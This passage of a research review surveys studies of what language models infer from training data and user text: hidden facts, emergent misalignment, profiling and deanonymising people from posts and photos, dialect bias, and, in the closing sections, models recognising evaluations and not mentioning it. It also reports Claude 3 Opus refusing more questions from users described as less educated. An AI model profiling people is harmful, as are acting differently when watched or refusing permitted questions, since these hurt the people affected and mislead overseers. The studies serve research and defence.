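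The code names might help by giving the model something to attach its conclusions to. To test this, the researchers trained models on triples of inputs and outputs, each from one of two unnamed functions. GPT-3.5 learned to continue the triples almost perfectly. It did poorly at picking the two functions from a list of five, though still better than the baseline. In the remaining task, the documents stated only whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. On average, the models assigned 80% probability to the correct value of each hidden digit, compared with 50% for guessing.

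### When the model draws the conclusion

In principle, a fine-tuned model could have memorised the distances and worked out the city only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues think this unlikely, because GPT-3.5 couldn't work out the city even with the distances in its prompt, so it probably couldn't do so by recalling them just before it answered. They tested this by putting up to 200 of the training documents into the original model's prompt and asking the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parities. On both function tasks it beat the baselines but did worse than the fine-tuned models. Going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped.

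The comparison is somewhat uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples per city and the researchers made no special effort to improve the prompts. When given the evidence in the prompt, GPT-4o, a later model, did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than the fine-tuned models.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a mechanism that fits this account. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using a common fine-tuning method called LoRA. LoRA leaves a layer's original weights W alone and trains a small addition to them, so that for an input x the layer computes

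h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where A and B are thin matrices, r is their width and α is a scaling constant. The addition contributes its own list of numbers to the model's internal processing. Wang and colleagues found that these numbers lay along almost the same direction whatever the text, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained a single list of numbers directly and added it wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as LoRA.

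Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, linked to everything it knows about the city, and that fine-tuning only has to connect the code to it. This would also help explain the trouble with Ankara, since a model probably has a stronger representation of Istanbul. Some details remain unclear. The obvious list of numbers to add would be the difference between the model's representations of the real name and of the code, but the lists learned in training bore little resemblance to it and differed from run to run.

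The result also depends heavily on the training method. When Wang and colleagues added LoRA to all of Gemma's layers instead of one, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on cities or functions. They suspect overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to generalise from them.

### Combining two stated facts

Models have done much worse when the hidden fact follows from two facts that the documents do state. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) taught models an invented person's year of birth and, separately, that a second invented person was born in the same year. The models, mainly LLaMA2-13B-chat, learned to recall more than 90% of the stated facts. But they gave the second person's year of birth correctly only 5% of the time, the rate for guessing among 20 possible years. Putting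 the two facts next to each other in the training text raised this to 6%. The models scored 100% when both facts were in the prompt.

These results are compatible with the City 50337 experiment. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris makes thousands of training documents easier to predict, so training rewards a model for learning it. In Hu's data, a model can learn each stated fact on its own, so knowing the second person's year of birth doesn't make any training sentence easier to predict. So a model is probably most likely to learn a hidden fact that explains a lot of the training data. The difficulty of the reasoning also matters. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* that performance on relations seen only in training changed with the complexity of the task.

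GPT-4o also had trouble reasoning from behaviour back to its source. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned it on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed GPT-4o a conversation in which it appeared to have behaved like one of these chatbots, and asked for its name. GPT-4o reliably identified only Pangolin. After seeing examples of Axolotl's style, it was less likely to answer "Axolotl" than with no examples at all. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

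### Whether the ability has grown

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave both models. On the cities task, this may be partly because it learned the distances better, with an average error of about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On coins, parities and unnamed functions, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there must come from using the same knowledge better. But OpenAI may also have built and fine-tuned the two models differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

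The evidence on newer models mostly concerns deduction. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025) describes earlier findings on combining two facts without written steps as mixed. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, can combine two or three real-world facts without written steps. Hu's negative result on models from 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence about current ones, although Greenblatt tested real facts and Hu's models learned facts about invented people from a short fine-tuning.

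Evans's reading list has four works on the inductive kind, all from 2024 or 2025. The one that repeats the city task used Gemma 3 12B, which is far smaller than today's leading models. The ability has probably grown along with models' other abilities, but none of the four works measures by how much.

### Facts about the user and about the model itself

The same kind of training can teach a model a sensitive attribute. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on data that never stated the user's gender but that the model could predict well only by inferring the gender. The researchers taught another model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", that appeared nowhere in its training data or prompts. Both models learned their secrets. The researchers designed the data to require this, so the results show that such learning is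 possible but not how often it happens by accident.

Models can also learn facts about themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose risky gambles, write insecure code, or steer a conversation partner into saying a particular word. They then asked the models about these habits. The model trained on gambles described itself as risk-seeking in every answer, and the one trained on insecure code described its code as insecure in 85% of answers. In the word game, the answers revealed the target word 56% or 66% of the time, depending on the word. As with City 50337, adding a single list of numbers to the model's processing had nearly the same effect as fine-tuning. A list learned from gambles led a model to describe its code as insecure, or the reverse, at rates of only 10% to 22%.

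It is unclear how much self-knowledge this involves. Fine-tuning on gambles may simply strengthen the concept of risk throughout the model, affecting both its choices and its answers about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead interprets the result as requiring access to the model's own internals. It also describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain by a single strengthened concept. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly assigned numerical weights for each attribute, and the model could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of its own choices.

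Studies disagree about how far to trust such reports. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them so, and as less harmful after further training had reversed the change. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained to describe themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's description of itself predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as it predicted the model's own, and models understated their harmful behaviour. Models can probably report a strong, newly trained habit more easily than their ordinary tendencies.

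### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also make a model give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model infers malicious intent from the code and generalises from that. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared.

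*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of internal directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's processing throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The training seems to have strengthened something the model already had, as Wang and colleagues proposed for City 50337. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied from question to question, and that a model's representations of the questions before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

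A change outside the training task does not always come from an inference. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using fewer than 100 examples for each. Both copies changed their political answers in much the same way, with no clear lean. If they had inferred a supporter's politics from the teams, the southern copy should have become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Asked to explain a maximum score for supporting abortion, the coastal copy once answered, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The training may have made the models less coherent, or more willing to express opinions of any kind.

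### Deleting a fact while its traces remain

If other documents depend on a fact, the fact stays in the training data even after a developer removes every document that states it. In Treutlein's notation, this filtering removes the documents that name z but leaves those that φ_T(z) produced without naming it. A developer who deletes a dangerous recipe may leave behind laboratory protocols that imply parts of it.

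The experiments may exaggerate this risk, because few real facts leave thousands of nearly identical traces. In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues thought that models were unlikely to draw dangerous conclusions in this way, because the tasks were simple and the results brittle. But they based that judgement on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Research on grammar suggests that ordinary text can also contain enough indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that language models learned a grammatical pattern even after all direct examples of it were removed from their training text. To find out what the models learned from instead, the study used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a model's behaviour. It set aside the direct examples and treated the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences as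 the indirect evidence. A commenter on the 2024 post had suggested using the same method to find and delete the traces of a dangerous fact. If those traces are as widespread as the evidence for grammar, this could mean deleting a lot of otherwise useful text.

Some traces may be unrecognisable to a human reader. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes began to express a love of cats. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, so it may not appear with other training methods.

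Deleting a fact from a finished model, known as unlearning, runs into the same problem. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model seemed to have forgotten that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, because its uncertainty about the statement, measured as entropy, rose from 0.411 to 1.205. But it was still fairly sure that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.726) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (entropy 0.361). Even if the model never combines these two facts, a user can ask for each and draw the conclusion. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore describes a stricter standard, under which nobody should be able to infer the deleted fact from the knowledge that remains.

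The privacy risk is probably greater for attributes than for identities. "City 50337" works like the codes that replace patients' names in medical records, and GPT-3.5 could identify the city because its earlier training had covered Paris extensively. That training included nothing about most patients, so the model has no name to connect with their codes. But it did cover diabetes, and many prescriptions, appointments and test results under one code could lead the model to connect that code with diabetes even if no record contains the diagnosis.

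## How much can current models work out about people from ordinary data?

In nearly every experiment on this question, the researchers ask the model for the inference. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reprints one such prompt, adapted from Staab and colleagues. The prompt describes the model as an expert in online profiling, proposes "a guessing game" about whoever wrote some Reddit comments, and asks for step-by-step reasoning and three guesses. The scores therefore measure what models can infer when asked, though anyone who has a person's text can use a prompt like this.

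### Forum comments

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2023, looking for eight attributes in 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves and rated how sure they were of each label. They then tested the models against the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". While labelling, they could see which forum a comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, but the models saw only the comments. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with a careful human reader, and the test leaves out any fact that no reader could work out.

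GPT-4, the best of the nine models, agreed with the readers 97.8% of the time on sex, 92.7% on place of birth, 91.5% on relationship status, 86.2% on location, 78.3% on age, 71.6% on occupation, 67.8% on education and 62.5% on income. With three guesses per attribute, it reached 95.2% agreement overall. The researchers estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

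Some of these attributes took little inference. About a quarter of the original labels (311 of 1,184) had the lowest difficulty grade, which includes many comments that more or less state the attribute. The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which blanks out places, dates, ages and similar details. For the five attributes the tool covers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, but only from 78% to 64% on labels of medium difficulty, because clues such as regional slang survived.

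Later systems have improved traceability more than accuracy. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) turns each user's posts into a network of linked facts, so that every guess can be traced to particular posts. Using GPT-4o, it got 86.7% of attributes right for 269 synthetic users, compared with 88.7% for Staab's simpler method on the same model. For 208 real Reddit users, GraphProfiler scored 80.8% on age and 88.5% on sex. The researchers took these users' age and sex from the labels they display beside their usernames, and removed comments that stated either one outright before running the test.

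The posts that the system cited for a guess typically made up about 3% of the user's history. To test whether they mattered, Khan and colleagues took 30 real users whose attributes the system had got right, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time. When they deleted the same number of random posts instead, it was right 88.3% of the time. That is a surprisingly large drop for such a small deletion, which suggests that the answers vary somewhat from run to run. The cited posts mattered, but the system could still make most of the inferences without them because people repeat themselves over a long history.

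How accurately a model guesses personal attributes depends on the model and on how specific the guess must be. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally guess attributes better than smaller ones in the same family, but this did not hold across families, where Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), four models guessed occupations from 50 tweets per user, and some that did well on broad occupational groups did worse on narrower ones.

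### Posts with pictures

Much of what most people post online includes photographs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, had six models that accept images guess personal attributes of more than 500 invented social-media users. Language models wrote the profiles and posts, and an image generator made the pictures. Two language models, both from families also being tested, scored each guess from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for Google's Gemini, which did best on most attributes, and the range across all six models.

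| Attribute | Gemini, text only | Gemini, text and images | All six models, text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 15.2 | 99.8 | 77.3–99.8 |
| Occupation | 71.1 | 78.4 | 67.3–78.4 |
| Age | 4.7 | 66.0 | 15.6–66.0 |
| Hobbies | 68.8 | 59.5 | 58.3–65.6 |
| Religious belief | 54.7 | 59.1 | 44.8–59.1 |
| Location | 50.6 | 56.4 | 37.8–56.4 |
| Shopping habits | 41.6 | 50.8 | 20.3–50.8 |
| Health | 38.8 | 50.7 | 34.5–50.7 |
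| Appearance | 9.5 | 33.9 | 18.7–33.9 |
| Relationship status | 25.1 | 27.3 | 10.8–28.7 |
| Education | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.7–38.3 |
| Income | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1–5.4 |

Pictures greatly improved the scores for sex and age, barely changed those for relationship status, and made every model worse at inferring hobbies, which people tend to write about. Income scores stayed below 6 for every model.

The judges presumably gave no marks for missing or hesitant answers, so these scores are not ordinary accuracies. From text alone, the six models averaged 18.5 on sex, where a coin toss would be right about half the time. An income score near zero may likewise reflect the form of the question as much as the difficulty of the inference, since GPT-4 picked the right income band 62.5% of the time when Staab and colleagues gave it a list to choose from.

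Li and colleagues also gave a subset of the profiles to 20 computer-science students, who could use search engines and language models. The students averaged 37 and took 486 minutes, while the four models in this comparison took between 57 and 196. Gemini's twelve attribute scores average 49, not the reported 54, and the other three models average 39 to 42, not the reported 47 to 50, so the models' lead over the students is smaller than the study claims. The students did better than all four models on education and relationship status.

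### Where a photograph was taken

A single picture can be enough for a model to locate someone. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tests whether models can name the country and find the street. The strongest commercial models did well on countries without looking anything up. Web search helped with streets, though how much depended on the model and the pictures, and the models remained less precise than people at fine-grained location. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive photographs far more accurately than non-experts did. Both results can be true, because a comparison with humans depends on who the humans are and how exact an answer must be. The gap at street level may have narrowed since 2025.

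A system can score well on a geolocation test by recognising a photographer's style or equipment instead of the place, if its training data included other pictures the photographer took there. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that this leakage is enough to change which systems rank best.

### Profiles built by web search

In all these tests, someone had already collected the data. An agent, a language model that can run searches and open pages, can collect it itself. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a person's full name and affiliation. In each round it writes search queries, drops results that look irrelevant or already known, extracts facts from the remaining pages and pictures, and adds, corrects or deletes entries in a profile. It then lists what the entries together imply and which gaps to search next.

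They first tried it on 30 authors of papers at a computer-science conference, with the authors' consent, and checked every fact by hand.

| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Correct | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 |
| Agent with Qwen3 | 19 | 78% | 2 |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 |

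Building a profile with Gemini cost less than $3. GPT-4o refused in 30% of cases, and the other models refused less often. Without web access, the same models got at most 7% of their facts right, which is good evidence that the agent was not just repeating pages memorised in training. But academics are easy targets because they publish so much about themselves.

Chen and colleagues ran the agent, with GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It found 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them when they checked their own profiles. The researchers' own checks of the same model gave a lower figure, 79%, so the volunteers may have been more lenient, or may have recognised true facts that an outsider could not verify.

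Much of such a profile comes from looking things up. Mireshghallah and Li distinguish inferring an attribute from gathering facts that are already public. In their example of gathering, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Websites sometimes require a pet's name to reset a password.

One volunteer's profile shows how an agent can combine gathering and inference. The agent found the volunteer's homepage, which linked to a public account about hobbies. Without that link, it could not have attributed the account's posts to the volunteer. Many posts had a time and a location at cafés around the volunteer's workplace in one city, which on its own added little to the job already listed. But weekend posts came from a second city week after week, so the agent concluded that the volunteer travelled between the two cities every week and had a family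 home in the second. It then estimated the volunteer's disposable income from regular posts at expensive restaurants in both cities. None of these conclusions appeared on any single page. The volunteer confirmed them all and was deeply shocked.

After the first few café posts, another adds almost no information because it reflects the same habit. The weekend and restaurant posts each add a good deal because they concern different parts of the person's life. The restaurant posts are probably the weakest evidence, since an employer or relative may be paying for the meals. Chen and colleagues picked this case out of 30 and do not report how many of the other profiles contained anything as revealing.

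### Putting a name to a pseudonym

An agent can also work out who someone is from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose names they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model first removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

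People who link to their own LinkedIn page were not trying hard to stay anonymous. A more realistic test used interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details partly redacted. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and apparently got 9 right (27%) and 2 wrong. Lermen and colleagues had to judge these matches by hand, so they can't be sure of the count.

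Researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts in four steps. A language model summarised each person's posts. A second program turned the summaries into lists of numbers and picked out the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. Other models chose the most likely match and checked it. Finally, the system gave the match a confidence score and made no guess if the score fell below a threshold. With the threshold set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system matched 45.1% of the profiles. Similarity search alone matched 4.4% at the same accuracy, and an older method that compares fixed attributes such as employers and cities matched 0.1%.

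Another of their experiments shows how small clues add up. They split each Reddit user's film discussions into two sets, as if the user had two accounts, and tried to match the sets using only the films mentioned. With 90% of its guesses right, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The forum posts were probably in the models' training data. Longer reasoning raised the share of LinkedIn matches from 36.0% to 45.1%, which Lermen and colleagues take as a sign that memorization alone does not explain the results. This is fairly weak evidence, because longer reasoning could also help a model retrieve memorized text. Whether a model relies on memorization makes little difference to the people concerned, unless they post somewhere that no developer has scraped.

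A bigger worry is that in these matching tests every person had an account in the pool. In reality most people would not, and the system has to stay silent about them. Lermen and colleagues give the share of guesses that are right as

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

where π is the share of people who do have a matching account, TPR the share of those whom the system matches correctly, FMR the share whom it matches to the wrong account, and FPIR the share of people without an account for whom it names one anyway. Take a system with a TPR of 45%, an FMR of 0.45% and an FPIR of 0.5%. If everyone has an account, 99% of its guesses are right. If one person in a hundred has, only 47% are.

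Lermen and colleagues report that a stricter threshold solves this. On Reddit histories split by date, they report that the attack still matched at least 9% of matchable users with 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, that requires an FPIR of about one in a million. But they tested only 5,000 people without a match, so the result depends on having seen no false match among them. The true FPIR could easily be hundreds of times higher, and then nearly all the guesses would be wrong.

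### Lucky guesses and wrong ones

Base rates matter for attributes as well. Staab and colleagues report accuracy for each attribute, but not the score for always giving the most common answer. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a privacy tool had changed "my wife" to "a family member" in a comment about travel photographs. ChatGPT still inferred that the writer was married, reasoning that the writer seemed to be at an age to have a family and that such people are often married. The guess was right, but it was less clever than it looks, because the same guess would have been made about millions of other people.

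This kind of guess tends to do well on synthetic profiles. Li and colleagues used software that based each invented user's income on their occupation and their hobbies on their age group, so a model that relies on stereotypes has an advantage it might not have with real people. Synthetic posts are also written to contain clues, whereas real users mostly write about other things. Khan and colleagues got similar overall scores on synthetic and real users, which is somewhat reassuring, but they tested eight attributes on the synthetic users and only age and sex on the real ones. Their scoring was also lenient, since naming the right country could count as a success when the user lived in a particular city.

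Wrong guesses also harm people. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and a reader has no easy way to tell which. A false match in the Hacker News experiment would attach one person's posts to another person's name. Higher accuracy may make the remaining errors more harmful, since people are more likely to act on a profile that is usually right.

### What people expect a model to infer

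Wang and colleagues mainly studied whether people can anticipate these inferences. They showed 240 adults in the United States short synthetic comments, each chosen because a language model could infer one of eight attributes from it. For each attribute, participants rated on a five-point scale how likely a model was to infer it. Two of the five points counted as a yes, so someone answering at random would identify the right attribute 40% of the time. Participants did so 48% of the time. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%, well below chance). Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

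The participants both overestimated and underestimated what the model could infer. For some comments, more than half expected the model to infer an attribute that it could not. Many of these mistakes were reasonable, such as assuming that a comment revealing where the writer was born would also show where they live now. The participants knew that the study was about inference and were looking for clues, so people in ordinary chats probably notice less than they did.

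Participants then tried to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute, and succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same instructions, succeeded 50% of the time. Most people paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. One comment revealed that its writer was a taxi driver by mentioning that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and a participant changed this to giving them rides. Replacing a detail with something more general worked better but sometimes failed. ChatGPT changed the Munich Residenz to "a famous palace" but kept the ghost of an executed monarch wandering its halls, and the model still answered Munich. A participant hid the city by changing the monarch to a man and the palace to a "local ghost story spot".

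Models have some of the same trouble judging what a combination of clues reveals. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph that shows a patient's wristband, a room number and a distinctive medical device, which together might narrow the patient down to a handful of people. Eight models rated the privacy risk of 6,736 images for the study. The leading models recognised obvious dangers such as a face or a passport but systematically underrated risks that came from combining details. The size of the error is uncertain, because the reference ratings came from a formula applied to labels by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and even human annotators agreed less about such details than about medical or financial information. Still, an operator who asks a model whether a picture is safe to share is likely to get an overly reassuring answer when no single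 detail in it looks private.

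## Do models act on inferences that nobody requested?

Those profiling scores leave open whether a model draws the same inferences while performing another job, and whether its answers change as a result.

A chat model that advises tenants might infer from a tenant's regional dialect that the tenant left school early. To test whether this inference affects the advice, researchers could send the same question in standard English. They could also add "I left school at sixteen" to a question that gives no other hint of the tenant's education. Or they could leave the question unchanged and remove the direction associated with education from the model's internal numbers.

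Each of the three tests can mislead. If changing the dialect changes the advice, the reason may be that the model processes the dialect less accurately, without inferring anything about schooling. Stating the fact shows what the model would do if it had drawn the inference, but not whether it ever draws it. Removal comes closest to isolating the inference, provided it removes nothing else. An effect that appeared in all three tests would be hard to dispute, but most studies run only one.

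### Demographic shortcuts in diagnosis

A diagnostic network can become more accurate by using race or sex if a disease is more common in one group in its training data. Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another have the disease, and that a certain shadow on an X-ray is three times as likely in patients who have it. The shadow raises the probability of disease to 25% in the first group (odds of 1/9 become 3/9) and to 43% in the second (1/4 becomes 3/4). If the hospital follows up everyone above 40%, patients with the shadow get a follow-up only if they are in the second group. At another hospital, where the disease is equally common in both groups, adjusting for group would be an error.

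*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the 2024 study that found age, race and sex in networks trained for diagnosis, also found that networks encoding more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups in their error rates. Training methods meant to stop networks from using demographics as a shortcut narrowed these gaps on patients from the same source as the training data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. The networks that did best at those hospitals often encoded the least demographic information.

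This is a correlation across networks, so something else could cause both the encoding and the gaps. A network may also do worse on a group because its training data included few patients from that group, even if it doesn't use group membership. Glocker and colleagues found that part of the gap in their chest X-ray networks disappeared when they corrected the test set for differences in the groups' makeup and in how common disease was. They concluded that predicting race from a frozen network can't establish whether the network uses race to diagnose.

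The results of Kim and colleagues suggest the same, since how well an attribute could be decoded was a poor guide to how much the diagnoses depended on it. Sutariya and Petersen's results do too, since cropping the images lowered the race score at a second hospital but barely changed the diagnostic score. However, an average score can hide a change for one group, so the stable diagnostic score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

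There is fairly good evidence that demographic encoding often accompanies unequal errors, but much less evidence that it causes them. An operator who measures only the encoding could therefore work hard to remove information that the diagnosis never depended on. Measuring error gaps only at the original hospital could also lead the operator to approve a correction that fails at another.

### Dialect, education and age in chat

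Chat models offer more ways to run the experiment, because researchers can reword a message without changing its meaning. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked the models to judge the writers. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

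The dialect clearly changed the output, but the models may not have inferred the writer's race. They may have absorbed a prejudice against the dialect itself, though the result for the defendant is the same either way. But no court decides cases on a single sentence, and a model that must convict or acquit on one has little evidence besides the dialect.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) instead stated the facts about the user in a short biography before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The model didn't have to infer anything, so the experiment shows only what a model might do after inferring a user's schooling or origin from their writing.

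The most reassuring early result came from OpenAI's tests of its own chatbot. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues gave it realistic requests, changed only the user's name, which often suggests gender and ethnicity, and had a language model compare the answers. They found no difference in overall quality, and fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. However, a name is a weaker clue than a long conversation, and a small rate can still affect many people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

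All of these models are now old, but Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found similar effects in later ones in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. Signs of a user's race, gender or age changed the models' medical advice for the same symptoms, their answers to factual political questions and the salaries they recommended. In the film experiment, Yan and colleagues suppressed an internal direction associated with race, which changed the recommendations.

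These studies make a strong case that identity clues can change a model's output when nobody asked it to consider identity. They offer weaker evidence that these changes have serious consequences, because the trials and salaries are hypothetical and the film recommendations do little harm. Researchers could settle this by comparing real decisions, such as who received a benefit or a referral, for users who differed only in how they wrote.

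### When a guess about the user is good service

A nurse and a worried parent may ask the same question about a child's fever. The nurse wants doses and thresholds, while the parent wants to know whether to go to hospital. A model that gave both the same answer would serve at least one of them badly. An objection to all unrequested inference would rule out tailoring answers in this way, along with the harmful cases.

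The objection must therefore be to particular inferences or particular uses of them. One useful test is whether the right answer depends on the inferred fact. A safe dose depends on the patient's age, and a clear explanation depends on what the reader already knows. A fair salary for a given job doesn't depend on race, and neither does the answer to a factual question about politics. A model that infers a user has had little schooling probably helps if it chooses shorter words, but if it refuses to answer, it withholds something it would have told a graduate.

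A useful inference can still be wrong, and the user may never find out. A nurse mistaken for a parent sees a vague answer and asks again, but a parent mistaken for a nurse may act on a dose intended for a professional. Llama-3.3-70B tended to classify women as men when they wrote about technical subjects, which shows that such mistakes can fall mostly on one group. When a mistake could do serious harm, the model could check with the user instead of relying on its inference.

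### Suspecting a test

A model can also infer things about its own situation that testers would rather it didn't, such as whether it is being tested. An evaluation measures a model's ordinary conduct only if the model behaves the same way outside it. In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in half of the testers' runs, they will measure a rate of 10.5%. If it suspects one in 96% of them, they will measure 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 1.8%, although its conduct outside the test has not changed.

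The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

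A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. A high rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a model that wondered about tests in every conversation would score 100%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The model's reasoning raised the idea that someone was evaluating its conduct in 14.0% of responses to HarmBench and 7.5% of responses to StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests, and in 9.5% of responses to real users' messages from WildChat. WildChat's users are anonymous and some were trying to break the chatbot's rules, so not all of these suspicions were unreasonable. Still, the model's suspicions were a poor guide to whether it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 may be much better at distinguishing tests from real use,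 but the 96% rate alone can't establish that.

Models can also mention tests less often even as they get better at recognising them. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison in which AISI measured both behaviours in two earlier Anthropic models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, without a question about it | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

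Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. But asking the models afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question itself suggests that there may have been a test. The newer model may have noticed the test without mentioning it, or realized only when asked.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six open models for signs that they could tell a test from ordinary use. They built a probe for each model from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated WildChat messages from questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test contained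 no sign that the model was aware of being evaluated, and the probe's score barely predicted which responses would contain one. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

This is some evidence that models represent a difference between tests and ordinary use, but it is weaker than it first appears because benchmark questions are worded differently from chat messages. A probe could separate the two by style even if the model had concluded nothing about its situation. However, adding the probe's direction to the models' activations made several of them mention tests more often, which suggests that the direction has some connection with the idea of being tested.

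### Whether suspicion changes conduct

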